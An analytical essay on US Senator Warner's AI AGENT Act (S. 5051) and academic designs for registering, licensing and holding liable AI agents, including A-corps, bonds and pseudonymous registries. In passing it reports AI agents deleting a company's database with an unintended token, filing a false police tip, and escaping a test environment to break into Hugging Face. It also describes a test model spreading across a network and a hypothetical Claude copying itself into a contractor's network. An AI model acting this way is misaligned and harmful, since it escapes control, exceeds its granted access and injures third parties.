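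Warner's main aim is to increase competition. If Amazon's customers could use only Amazon's shopping assistant, a start-up with a better one could not reach them, and Amazon's assistant might favor products that earn Amazon more. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) traces the idea to Warner's ACCESS Act of 2019, which would have made large social media platforms let users take their data to competitors. Congress never passed it, although Warner tried again with two other senators in *S. 1634* (U.S. Senate, 2025).

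### From the June draft to S. 5051

Warner released a discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), for comment on June 29 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analyzed the introduced bill and described the same main parts: a user's right to appoint an agent, access to platforms, duties on agents, and an FTC register. Both versions are 25 pages long, so the basic scheme apparently did not change during the three weeks of comments.

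The Congressional Record (2026) lists Warner as the only sponsor. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee, and it had shown no sign of further progress by early December. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends.

### Who would have to register

The bill applies to a "custodial user agent", which the June draft defines as a software agent that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf. The arrangement must be "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable". The definition does not require AI, so a simple program that reorders cat food every month could qualify.

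A provider is anyone who operates or offers such an agent. In the draft, that includes a user who runs one only for herself. A programmer who builds a shopping agent at home from an open-weight model would therefore have to register with the FTC if she wanted it to use a platform's interface. But companies are clearly the main target, and Davis Wright Tremaine reads S. 5051 as assuming that consumers will get their agents from other businesses.

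The draft covers social networks, online shops, personal finance services and AI services that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year. A popular chatbot might therefore have to admit other companies' agents, while a small camera shop would not.

### How registration would work

Suppose a start-up sells an agent that buys groceries on a large shopping platform. Under the June draft:

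1. The start-up registers with the FTC before its agent uses the platform's interface. The FTC may accept self-attestation, which means that the company simply declares that it meets the terms.
2. A customer authorizes the agent, and the platform checks the authorization under procedures that the FTC will set.
3. The FTC or an outside certification body evaluates the registration within 180 days of receiving it.
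4. If the start-up or its agent breaks the bill's duties, the FTC can remove the start-up from the register, and platforms can then turn its agents away.

The draft requires registration, but not evaluation, before access. The grocery agent could apparently shop for almost six months on the basis of the company's unverified claims, whereas ATF checks a quarry's managers before it issues an explosives permit. In *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, Warner's office writes that outside certifiers would "accelerate pre-vetting", so it may expect earlier checks than the draft requires. The scheme starts as registration and becomes more like licensing once the FTC has assessed the company.

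Warner's draft also leaves the FTC to decide what a provider must tell it, whereas Britain's law on driverless cars requires a postal address where officials can serve notices. The register would list providers and wouldn't have to give each agent a code. NIST would have to find or write standards for checking an agent's identity and its registration status, which could help a platform connect an agent to its provider.

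Under the draft, a platform may refuse an agent if its provider has not registered, if the agent repeatedly facilitates fraud, or if the customer has withdrawn permission. The draft doesn't require refusal, so it is weaker than the verification duties that some scholars want across the whole economy. Platforms will often want to turn agents away anyway, either for security or to protect their own assistants. A platform that rejects an agent on security grounds would have to explain the decision to the FTC and the provider. The provider could appeal to the FTC and would have 14 days to fix the problem, though the draft puts that figure in brackets as still open.

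Warner's office justifies registration with the example of "This Is Your Digital Life", the Facebook quiz app that gathered data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The example is a better argument for vetting providers than for identifying them, because Facebook already knew that the app belonged to Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic. Kogan had presented it as a research app used by psychologists, and a register that relied on his own declaration might have repeated that description.

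### The agent's duties and the provider's

The June draft places most of its duties on the agent. The agent must protect the user's data, follow her instructions and reasonable expectations, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It can't benefit itself at her expense, cause her foreseeable harm, or use her data for advertising. It also can't pass her authority to another company's agent without her specific permission. Neither a contract nor the user's consent can waive these duties.

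Software can't pay a fine, so the provider must take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply. The provider also answers for a "pattern or practice" of violations by any of its agents. If the grocery agent orders the wrong brand of flour once, that alone doesn't count as a violation by the start-up, but repeatedly choosing brands that pay the start-up a commission does.

The draft is inconsistent about whether a single serious violation, such as an agent emptying someone's bank account, is enough to remove a provider. Under one clause, an agent's violations count as the provider's only when they form a pattern, but another clause requires the FTC to set rules for removing any provider whose agent "has violated" a duty. The summary from Warner's office has the same inconsistency, requiring repeat violations in one place but not in another. A court could reconcile the two clauses in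 several ways, and Congress would do better to settle the question before such a case arises.

The FTC would enforce the bill as it enforces its rules against unfair and deceptive practices. Knowing violations of those rules carry civil penalties of more than $50,000 each, and under the draft each affected user would count as a separate violation. A provider that knowingly sold the data of 1,000 users could therefore face a penalty of over $50 million. Deregistration might hurt the company more, because it would end its guaranteed access to every large platform.

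Agents must keep real-time records of what they do for a user and show them to her on request. The draft sets no minimum period for keeping these records, whereas an explosives supplier must keep its sales records for five years. The draft also exempts records the user has told the agent to delete. That protects an honest user's privacy, but a thief could use the agent to place fraudulent orders and then have it erase the evidence.

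### What an injured third party could find out

Suppose a woman in Ohio sells lamps through the same shopping platform. An agent buys $3,000 worth with a stolen card, and the bank takes the money back from her. The platform can probably identify the provider whose agent placed the order, but the draft doesn't require it to tell her.

The FTC wouldn't have to publish the register either, although it probably would. Warner's office, in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), calls it a "registry of trusted, secure AI agents", and consumers could hardly rely on a list they couldn't see. The FTC already publishes a register for clothing companies. A shirt label may show a registered number instead of the company's name, and anyone can look it up on the FTC's website.

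The planned list would give the lamp seller the name of the company that provided the agent, but not the customer who used it, unless he had registered an agent of his own. CyberScoop's description of the list as a way to establish human ownership of agents is therefore too optimistic in her case. She would still need a subpoena to get his name from the company. The bill would make that somewhat easier, because the provider would be known to the FTC and would have to keep records, as long as the thief hadn't deleted them.

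She couldn't sue anyone under the draft itself, because it creates no private right of action (a right for individuals to enforce the law in court). She also isn't on the list of those who may file a complaint with the FTC. The list includes users, large platforms and agents, though by "agents" Warner's office presumably means their providers. The office could have included a right to sue. On the same day that he introduced the bill, Warner announced another that would let survivors of AI-generated child sexual abuse material sue, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026).

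The lamp seller could still sue for fraud or negligence under state law, since the draft overrides state laws only where they conflict with it. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that S. 5051 doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority, or when an agent can legally bind its user. A user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" might get a far more expensive room than he expected, and the bill wouldn't determine whether he, the hotel or the provider has to pay.

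The draft postpones part of this problem. It tells the FTC to set up a working group with other agencies to propose ways to protect businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse and honest mistakes, but sets no deadline for the proposals. Senator Hawley wants to address liability directly, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. A liability law would work well alongside Warner's register if both applied to the same company, but Hawley's proposal focuses on the model's developer, while the register would list the agent's provider.

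### Agents that never use the interface

Under Warner's bill, providers would register to gain access to online services that can currently block their agents, whereas drivers register their cars because the police can stop them if they don't. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped in customers' accounts, and accused the company of disguising the agent as a human customer. Under the bill, Perplexity could register and use an official interface, and Amazon would need a good reason to refuse it access.

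But Perplexity could also leave its agent in the browser. As Davis Wright Tremaine notes, S. 5051 doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and deal with a platform "as" the user. The bill creates a separate way for agents to access platforms, but bans advertising and profiling by providers that use it. A company that makes money from customers' data would have to give up that income, so some providers may find it more profitable to keep their agents in the browser.

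The register would also miss agents that deal only with smaller websites and agents that no user has authorized to act on a large platform. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database was working on a cloud server, not managing a customer's account on a consumer platform. The agent that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police used a small public website.

Warner cited the attack on Hugging Face when he presented his AI bills, but this one would not have required OpenAI to register the agents responsible, which represented no customer and didn't ask for access. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that a swarm of agents had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to a METR investigation described by Davis Wright Tremaine. The bill's security standards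 might encourage platforms to prepare for such attacks, but the public learned whose agents these were because OpenAI disclosed it.

### Objections to the records, the certifiers and the FTC

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that the technology is ready. She argues that the draft bill needs reliable records of what an agent did and why, but that an agent's account of its own reasoning is not yet reliable. When several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to the agent that caused it.

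The objection about reasoning is partly too strong, because the draft calls for records of an agent's actions, not its motives. A log showing that the grocery agent spent $400 at 3:10 a.m. is much easier to produce than a trustworthy explanation of why, and is often enough to show whose agent it was. The explanation matters more when the FTC has to decide whether the agent was disloyal or merely mistaken. Goodman herself doesn't think the technical gaps are fatal. She argues that laws can push companies to develop better auditing if the government has the institutions to support it.

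The draft allows little time for that. NIST would have 180 days after the bill became law to identify suitable protocols or publish model standards. In November, engineers at the IETF were still discussing what a working group on agents' audit trails might cover. Platforms would have to give competitors their interface documentation within the first 120 days, and might then have to rewrite it to match NIST's standards.

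Certification raises a similar difficulty, since an outside body would have to judge whether an agent is loyal to its user. Goodman calls that a very hard technical problem, and even a well-meaning provider may not fully control what its agent does. Yet a certificate would create a presumption that the provider complies, which the FTC would need evidence to overcome. The draft bars certifiers that get most of their revenue from a single provider or platform, but one that got 40% from each of two large providers would still qualify and might hesitate to fail either. Periodic reassessments would help if the FTC were willing to drop a lenient certifier.

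The FTC would also need enough staff to evaluate registrations within 180 days, including those of people who run agents only for themselves. Outside certifiers could take over much of this work, but the FTC would still have to supervise them, hear appeals from rejected providers and investigate complaints. The FTC's chair has also said he would rather try existing laws before writing new ones.

Goodman's last concern is that the registration requirement in particular may depend on more political independence than the FTC now has. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. A White House that disliked a company could press the FTC to find that the company's AI agents had been careless and remove the company from the register. The company could challenge the decision in court, but it might lose many of its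 customers before a judge ruled.

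## Scholars' designs for a register of AI agents

Senator Warner's register would cover only agents seeking official access to the largest platforms. Legal scholars have designed registers that could cover agents throughout the economy, including an agent that orders catalogs from a local print shop. The designs differ over whether to list each agent or the company behind it, and over whether anyone should have to use the register.

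### Hadfield's public register and the duty to check it

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, makes the legal case for registration in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). A plaintiff ordinarily has to name a defendant, show that the court has authority over that defendant and deliver the legal papers. A person's home address is usually enough to establish the court's authority and to deliver the papers. A company has to register in a state where it does business and name somebody there to accept papers for it. An AI agent has no such name or address. A "John Doe" lawsuit like the camera shop's only postpones the problem, because the plaintiff has to identify the defendant before she can collect anything.

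Hadfield calls it "glib" to say that the user is the one to sue, because the people who deal with an agent may not know who its user is. In mid-2025, OpenAI's Operator agent still needed its user to enter a name and card details for each purchase, which hid the problem. Developers want agents that can work for days without such help. Such an agent could order stock, rent a warehouse and hire people before anyone learned who its user was.

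Hadfield proposes treating AI agents much as the law treats companies. A customer who sues a company doesn't have to track down the shareholders, because a public record shows where to send the legal papers. An agent would likewise need an entry in a public register, linking it to the person or business the legislature made liable, whether the user or the developer of the underlying model. She thinks there is a reasonable chance that agents will eventually need to own property and be sued in their own names. They would then also need assets or insurance to pay claims.

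Under Hadfield's plan, businesses would do most of the enforcement, an idea she takes from an earlier proposal, written with two others, to register the most advanced AI models. Anyone who dealt with an agent would have a legal duty to check that its registration was valid, just as employers already have to check that a new hire may legally work in the country and banks have to check that a company exists before they open an account for it. If the agent broke the rules, the government could revoke its registration, and everyone with that duty would have to turn it away. Hadfield calls this a kind of "off-switch". The agent could keep running, but it could no longer lawfully buy, sell or hire.

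The off-switch works only if the checks are frequent and automatic. A print shop that looked up an agent in January and did not check again would miss a revocation in February. The shop also has to know that it is dealing with an agent, which is hard if the agent works inside its user's browser. A fair law would probably have to excuse businesses that had no reason to suspect an agent, and that would give dishonest operators a strong reason to disguise theirs.

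Refusing to trade also does nothing to agents that aren't trading, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

### A pseudonymous register from an August workshop

Hadfield also helped design a voluntary register. In August 2026, she and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, hosted a two-day workshop attended by 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Later that month, she published the design with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, and Leo Wu, a program manager there (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026).

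An agent would register with an independent registry, which would record the agent's principal, the person or company it acts for. The registry would then issue a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier" that hides the principal's name. "Pairwise" normally means that the agent has a different identifier for each party it deals with, so two shops can't combine their records to follow one customer. This would solve much of the privacy problem with putting a real name on every request.

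The registry could also hold a profile of the agent that lists the models it runs on, the tests run on those models, the agent's provider and the limits of its authority. Each business would decide whether to ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that its identifier exists, or ask for details from the profile. Hadfield and colleagues expect stricter checks before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or has biological material made. A neutral third party could keep the most sensitive records in escrow and release them only through legal process after an agent had caused harm.

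A disclosure might go like this for a print shop in Toledo:

1. A clothing wholesaler's purchasing agent registers, and the wholesaler's name and address go into escrow.
2. The agent orders 5,000 catalogs for $6,000, payable in 30 days, and gives the shop its identifier.
3. The shop's software asks the registry whether the identifier is valid and whether the agent may spend $6,000. The registry confirms both without naming the wholesaler.
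4. The shop delivers the catalogs, and nobody pays.
5. The shop shows a court the order, the identifier and the unpaid invoice, and the court orders the escrow holder to disclose the principal.
6. The shop sues the wholesaler for $6,000.

The print shop needs one court order, while the camera shop in Denver might need two subpoenas, and it knows from the start who has the information. But it still has to pay a lawyer and wait for a judge. Hadfield and colleagues also write that outsiders could trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary", which sounds quicker, but they don't explain which requests the registry should grant without a court order.

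They compare the identifier to a license plate, which also means little until someone looks it up. The comparison is accurate in that both keep the number separate from the name. But a plate shows the same number to everyone, so two witnesses in different towns can tell that they saw the same car. If one agent cheated two print shops, each shop would have a different identifier, and neither could tell that the same agent was responsible unless the registry connected their complaints.

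A plate is also visible to strangers, such as a cyclist the car has just hit. The workshop's identifier goes to parties that deal with the agent and ask for it, so the owner of a hacked website would not receive it. Nothing in this design stops an agent from operating without an identifier, though some businesses may refuse to serve it.

The design's advantage is that it could be set up quickly, because it needs no new law or government agency and could use existing technical standards. But in her own paper, Hadfield warns that private registers can manage only the relationships between their members and the parties to a transaction, and concludes that protecting third parties will require public registration. By that reasoning, the workshop's registry could help businesses that trade with agents long before it helped anyone else.

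### Werbach's three tiers

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, tries to make registration attractive enough that governments don't have to require it. Kevin Werbach, who teaches at the Wharton School, takes the idea from company law. People register companies willingly because doing so limits how much they can lose. His register would offer agents' deployers a similar bargain in three tiers:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
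- Standard registration records more about the agent and gives its deployer some legal protection.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond and a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes.

In *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a standard entry would show what the agent is for, who is responsible for deploying it, which data it may use and how autonomous it is. The standard tier is therefore the first that would clearly be useful to an injured person, because a basic entry, like one in the hardware-based registry, might identify an agent without naming anyone who answers for it.

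Werbach would have deployers post a surety bond, a promise to pay people with valid claims. Many US states already require such bonds from car dealers and building contractors. Deployers would post the bond through a smart contract, a program on a shared digital ledger that pays out when agreed conditions are met. A Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read, would contain the dispute terms.

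A bookkeeping firm might post a $100,000 bond for an agent that pays its clients' bills. Suppose the agent pays one client's supplier $30,000 twice, and the firm goes bankrupt before the client notices. If the contract sends disputes to an arbitrator, and the arbitrator finds for the client, the program releases $30,000 from the bond to her. Knowing the firm's name would not have been enough to get her money back. A stranger would have a harder time claiming on the bond, because a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone the agent had defamed, for example, would probably have to win in court first.

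Nobody would have to check an agent's registration, but courts, insurers and customers could consult it. Werbach expects the records to make an insurance market possible, since an insurer can hardly price the risk of an agent it knows nothing about. Insurance would give deployers another reason to register. An unregistered agent could still operate, but its deployer would go without the legal protection and might have trouble finding insurance.

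The order of the tiers is questionable. A deployer would receive legal protection at the standard tier but would not have to post a bond until the full tier. If the protection limits the deployer's liability, an injured person's claim could be capped, with no fund to pay even the capped amount. Werbach's safeguard is "veil-piercing", the power of courts to make a company's owners pay its debts. Courts use it sparingly, and it requires a lawsuit.

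Blycha and colleagues point out that Werbach's remedies come after the damage. In their design, software would compare each important act with the agent's recorded authority and block anything outside it. That could stop the bookkeeping agent from making a payment above its limit, but not necessarily from making a duplicate payment, because the agent had authority to pay that supplier $30,000.

### The A-corp, and thin and thick identity

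*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with an imaginary case set in 2030. A user lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT-7, and sends out cheap Qwen agents to examine nearby networks. The connection improves, but three months later two FBI agents arrive and say the home has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Records show that something calling itself a particular build of Claude approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

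Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links an act to a human who may have to answer for it, as a number plate does. "Thick" identity tells one AI from another, so that the law can penalize the AI that did the harm. They think the law will need both, because even a careful owner can't foresee or watch every decision an agent makes. If a Walmart employee commits a murder for his own reasons, the law punishes him and doesn't rely on suing Walmart.

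Their argument requires only that an AI system pursue a goal and change course when an action would lose it money or computing power, not that it have feelings. But the penalty has to reach the right target, which they illustrate with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty does wrong, Anna gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about Anna, then Betty has no reason to stop. If the twins share a goal and don't mind which of them achieves it, punishing only one is useless, because the other will carry on.

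Seventeen copies of Claude might be one agent with seventeen parts, or seventeen agents whose aims begin to differ as soon as they receive different instructions. An outsider can't easily tell which, and looking inside the model doesn't settle it, since nobody can reliably read its goals from its parameters.

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid counting AI agents by registering a company instead. Humans would own this "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only when somebody recorded it publicly. A national register would hold the owners' names and the A-corp's public keys.

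The AI in charge of an A-corp would hold the A-corp's private key and could give other AI systems tokens with narrower powers. One token might let a system inspect network settings but not change them, and another might let a system spend up to $100. Anything done with a valid token would legally be the A-corp's act. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp would have no such defense for these systems. Taken literally, the rule would even make the A-corp liable for what a thief did with a copied key. That would be harsh, but it would give everyone involved a good reason to guard the key.

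For thin identity, this is the most complete of the four designs, because a signed act can be traced to a company and then to named humans. It works less well in the case that Arbel and colleagues invented to introduce it. The agents in that case got into the contractor's network with default passwords, and a router that accepts a default password doesn't require an A-corp's credentials. The break-in would therefore leave no signed token, though investigators might find one if the agents had used it to buy something along the way.

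The argument about thick identity is more speculative. An AI that runs an A-corp needs the company's money and computing power to pursue its goals, so it should give broad powers only to systems that share those goals. If it chooses badly, the A-corp will waste its money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave as coherent agents that respond to fines, however many copies they contain.

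That is plausible for an A-corp that runs a warehouse for ten years, but much less so for one that somebody sets up for a single fraud and doesn't expect to last. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models change their behavior as the legal incentives change, but behavior in a simulation is weak evidence that the prospect of a lawsuit in two years would deter an agent. They concede that the human owner could take the profits and close the company, leaving the AI with little to lose. They suggest that owners might let an AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a sort of salary.

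Arbel and colleagues would eventually require A-corps by law because they think voluntary registration would miss too many cases. A pedestrian doesn't choose which company's vehicle hits her. Some agents will present false credentials, some customers prefer anonymous sellers, and many businesses would rather not scrutinize profitable orders. These objections apply equally to the August workshop's registry and to Werbach's tiers.

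Under the mandatory version, an agent that took economically significant actions would have to act through an A-corp, and businesses would have to check its credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused, and unregistered agents would lose access to banks and payment systems. A milder version would apply only in areas such as finance, healthcare and driving.

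Arbel and colleagues are not entirely consistent about privacy. They want public records of who owns each A-corp, but they also compare its credential to a credit card, which lets a shop take payment while the bank keeps the cardholder's details. With a public register, a shop could look up the owners' names without any legal process, and an owner who used an A-corp to book medical appointments might reasonably object.

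### Copies, mergers and agents that last seconds

Copying is less of a problem if the register only has to lead to a human. A thousand copies of a purchasing agent could share one entry, as a hobbyist's drones share one FAA number, and the print shop would still find the wholesaler. Hadfield's public register could work this way if copies were allowed to use the original's entry, but she leaves that open.

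It becomes a serious problem when something of value depends on the individual agent. If a deployer could run 1,000 copies on the bookkeeping firm's $100,000 bond, there would be only $100 behind each. Werbach's scheme would need a rule for this, perhaps one that ties the size of the bond to how much the copies can spend in total. Revocation is similarly difficult. If each copy has its own entry, an operator can replace a banned agent in seconds. If all the copies share one entry, a single bad copy can shut down the rest, as a few cars did to Waymo's whole fleet on California's freeways.

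Hadfield and colleagues want an identity system that records which agents came from which and works whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They don't explain how their registry would meet this requirement. An agent that exists for 20 milliseconds would have almost no time to fill in a profile, so it would have to use an entry somebody made beforehand. Werbach's standard tier has the same problem, because a description of an agent's function and permissions suits a lasting product better than a helper that another agent creates for one search.

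A-corps handle short-lived agents best because the company is already in the register, a new copy needs only a token, and the signed record remains after the copy is gone. They also handle mergers most clearly. If two companies' agents combined their memories and instructions, a register of individual agents would have to decide whether the result was an old agent or a new one, and which company answered for it. With A-corps, the company whose key signed an act would be responsible for it. The injured party would know whom to sue, though that company might sometimes be the one that contributed less to the bad decision.

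None of these registers can control a copy that has escaped from its operator. Blycha and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers on a network in four of five trials, though Anthropic had made the break-ins trivially easy. They argue that such a copy would have trouble buying computing power or selling its work if businesses refused unregistered agents. The refusals would matter more as more businesses joined in, but they would have little effect on a copy that ran on stolen machines and never bought anything.

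### Straw registrants and foreign operators

A swindler could probably pay somebody $200 to put their own name on a registration form. A court could then use Hadfield's register to begin a case, but the defendant would have no money and would never have seen the agent. The duty to check wouldn't help, because the registration would be valid. In the workshop's design, a court order would release the same useless name from escrow. Hadfield and colleagues don't specify how the registry should verify a principal's identity, though this matters a great deal.

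Requiring an A-corp's owners to disclose their identities should make it harder for them to hide behind a chain of companies, as the owners of Montana-registered cars do. But it wouldn't stop a paid stand-in from claiming to be the owner. Arbel and colleagues want civil and criminal penalties for false credentials, but a stand-in's credentials might be genuine.

Werbach's bond is the best protection against straw registrants, because somebody has to put up money whatever name is on the form. An insurance company that guarantees the bond will want to know whom it is backing. The basic and standard tiers lack this protection, and a swindler is more likely to register there.

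A bond also helps with foreign operators, because a court can sometimes reach the money when it can't reach the operator. Hadfield's plan for AI models would require foreign developers to register before selling to customers in the country. The same approach could work for agents. A company in Singapore that wanted its agent to buy from American suppliers would have to register the agent and, under rules like those for companies, name somebody in the United States to accept legal papers.

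The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has warned that companies run by algorithms would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries can control access to their markets and to computing power, and that governments could eventually recognize one another's A-corps if they met minimum standards. Control over market access gives the United States leverage over an operator who wants American customers, but a fraud ring abroad that sends agents to break into websites doesn't need to register. The workshop's registry has even less leverage over the ring, because no law requires anyone to join.

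### Could an A-corp shield the people behind it?

Governments have begun to consider companies run by AI. On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies", and Delaware followed in July with a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company". Hadfield and colleagues worry that people could escape liability by shifting it onto an agent with legal personhood. They also doubt that agents need this status, because existing law on injuries, property and companies can hold people responsible.

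An A-corp's owners would normally have limited liability, so they could lose what they had put into the company but not their homes or savings. Arbel and colleagues give several reasons to accept this:

- An owner who told the A-corp to do something wrong, or carelessly created a dangerous AI system, would still be personally liable.
- Courts could also make owners pay if they had given the company too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide a fraud.
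- Where an owner could not have prevented the harm, making her pay would not prevent similar harm in future.
- Limited liability would encourage people to put their agents in the register.

They would let courts or legislators weaken the shield if it worked badly.

The point about prevention leaves out compensation. If an agent causes $200,000 of damage that nobody could have foreseen, somebody has to bear the loss, and the owner who profits from the agent deserves less sympathy than a bystander. An owner who knows she will have to pay may also run fewer agents or give them less risky work. The argument about encouraging registration makes sense while A-corps are voluntary, but it is much weaker once the law requires them, as Arbel and colleagues eventually want.

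A taxi case they cite shows how little protection courts may offer. A New York cab hit a pedestrian named Walkovszky. The company that owned it had two cabs, each with the minimum $10,000 of insurance. Walkovszky claimed that the company's owner, Carlton, had divided a larger business into ten such companies. In 1966 New York's highest court held that Carlton did not have to pay personally just because the company had little money and minimal insurance. Walkovszky could easily identify the company that owned the cab, but it didn't have enough money.

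An owner could similarly divide a hundred agents among fifty A-corps. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each company, and the inconvenience of running so many, would discourage this. Both might be small for companies that software can set up and run, and the proposal doesn't set a minimum amount of capital.

The alternative to an A-corp may be worse, though, because people can already put an agent's business into an ordinary limited liability company, and many states don't require such a company to disclose its owners. An A-corp would give them much the same protection from liability but make them identify themselves. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the three scholars fault Argentina's bill for leaving out the identification requirement. The bill would make an automated company pay for harm its agents cause and put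 "Automatizada" in its name, but the scholars write that the liability rule "cannot find its defendant" without registers, keys and disclosure of owners.

They respond similarly to a warning from the historian Yuval Noah Harari that legal personhood would give AI broad access to financial, economic and political systems. They argue that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration at least provides names and assets to pursue legally. This is a good reason to prefer A-corps to anonymous companies, but it doesn't justify giving the owners limited liability, since the law could require registration without granting it.

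Fortune (2026) describes Delaware's proposal as a supervised trial in which only participants that followed the rules would get limited liability. The trial would include capital tied to participants' liability and a way to shut a system down, and consumer protection and criminal law would apply in full. Arbel and colleagues could adopt a similar condition by combining the A-corp with Werbach's bond, so that owners got limited liability only after setting aside money for claims. Somebody would have to set the amount for each kind of agent, because enough for one that orders catalogs would be far too little for one that can break into a hospital's network.

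## Licensing high-capability agents and the people who run them

Licensing proposals are meant for agents that could, for example, break into a hospital's network. Before anyone could apply for a license, legislators would have to decide what it covers, which could be a model, a company, or a dangerous permission, such as permission to move large sums of money or order biological materials.

### What the license would cover

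A license for a model would resemble Britain's authorization of a type of vehicle. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so an authority could examine each model closely, and one decision would cover every agent that runs on that model. But the same model can run both a booking agent and an agent that hunts for security flaws. A license in the developer's name also wouldn't identify the operator.

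A license issued to a company would still apply when the company changed models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A rule about the company can cover both the new models that developers introduce every few months and the models they run but never release. The paper is about companies that build models, but a legislature could also license operators, much as ATF issues explosives permits to quarries.

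A license for a permission would apply only when an agent takes a particular kind of action. A laboratory might need one before its agent could order synthetic DNA, but a travel agency wouldn't need one for its booking agent. In practice, somebody can usually check, because a bank sees the transfer and a DNA manufacturer sees the order, whereas people outside the operator's office may not know which model an agent runs on.

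### Compute, capability and permission thresholds

Any of these licenses needs a threshold, or it would apply even to a program that reorders household supplies. Existing laws on advanced models mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's of 10²⁶.

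A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts, and an inspector could compare that figure with the company's bills for chips and electricity. But compute is a poor guide to danger. Developers keep learning to get more out of the same amount, so a model just under the threshold next year may be better at hacking than one just over it today. Compute also doesn't reflect what the agent has access to, and a mediocre model with the password to a company's bank account can do more damage than a brilliant one without it.

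A threshold could instead depend on tests, for example on whether a model completes more than half of a standard set of hacking tasks. Tests measure the abilities that worry people much more directly. But the results come only after the developer has built the model, and they vary with the tools and time that testers give it. A developer that wants to avoid licensing also has little reason to help its model perform at its best. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is responsible for running such tests. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the center-left think tank Third Way, argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable and systematic assessments.

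A permission threshold might require a license for any operator whose agents can move more than $50,000 a day. The limit would have to cover all of the operator's agents together. If it applied to each agent separately, 500 agents with a cap of $1,000 each could move $500,000 a day without a license.

In their August article, Hadfield and colleagues worry that agents shut out of ordinary payment systems would turn to cryptocurrency. They suggest that developers train their models to refuse such payments unless a person has authorized them. That could work for a model on the developer's own servers, but someone running an open-weight model could train it to stop refusing.

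A permission threshold also misses an agent that uses a permission nobody meant to give it, as the PocketOS agent did with the token it found. It is still the most useful of these thresholds for identifying an operator, because a bank or a DNA manufacturer will normally have a record of its customer. A compute threshold is better suited to a register of developers.

### The 2023 proposal for a register of frontier models

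Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, proposed a register of that kind. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company. They started from the observation that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. Their scheme had three parts:

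1. Each country would keep a register of models above a threshold of size and capability, set near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.
2. Developers would have to give the register a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. They would not hand over the model itself.
3. Nobody could lawfully deploy an unregistered model or use its services.

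In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the register at first. A developer that gave inadequate or deceptive information would face substantial penalties, including at least the loss of its registration.

A developer would have to disclose facts about its model but not pass a test, so this is registration rather than licensing. But the government could make a model unlawful to use by revoking its registration, as it normally can with a license. In her later paper, Hadfield suggests that the government could even suspend a model that had broken no rule, perhaps because one developer had reported a dangerous capability that others had not yet tested their own models for. Customers' software might have to check a model's registration every time it used the model.

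Hadfield also gives a reason for the threshold that partly answers the complaint about compute. It was meant to mark the point where governments no longer know what companies are building, not the point where models become dangerous, and she expected it to move. It would have had to move quickly, because a register that had kept the 2023 threshold would by now be full of unremarkable models.

*AI Model Registries* (2024), written with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, turned the idea into a fuller design for a central government database. Neither version would do much for someone harmed by an agent. The 2023 register would be confidential and would name developers, most of which are already well known, while the print shop with an unpaid invoice needs the operator's name. But officials would at least know which companies to contact about models capable of a serious attack.

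### The law in late 2026

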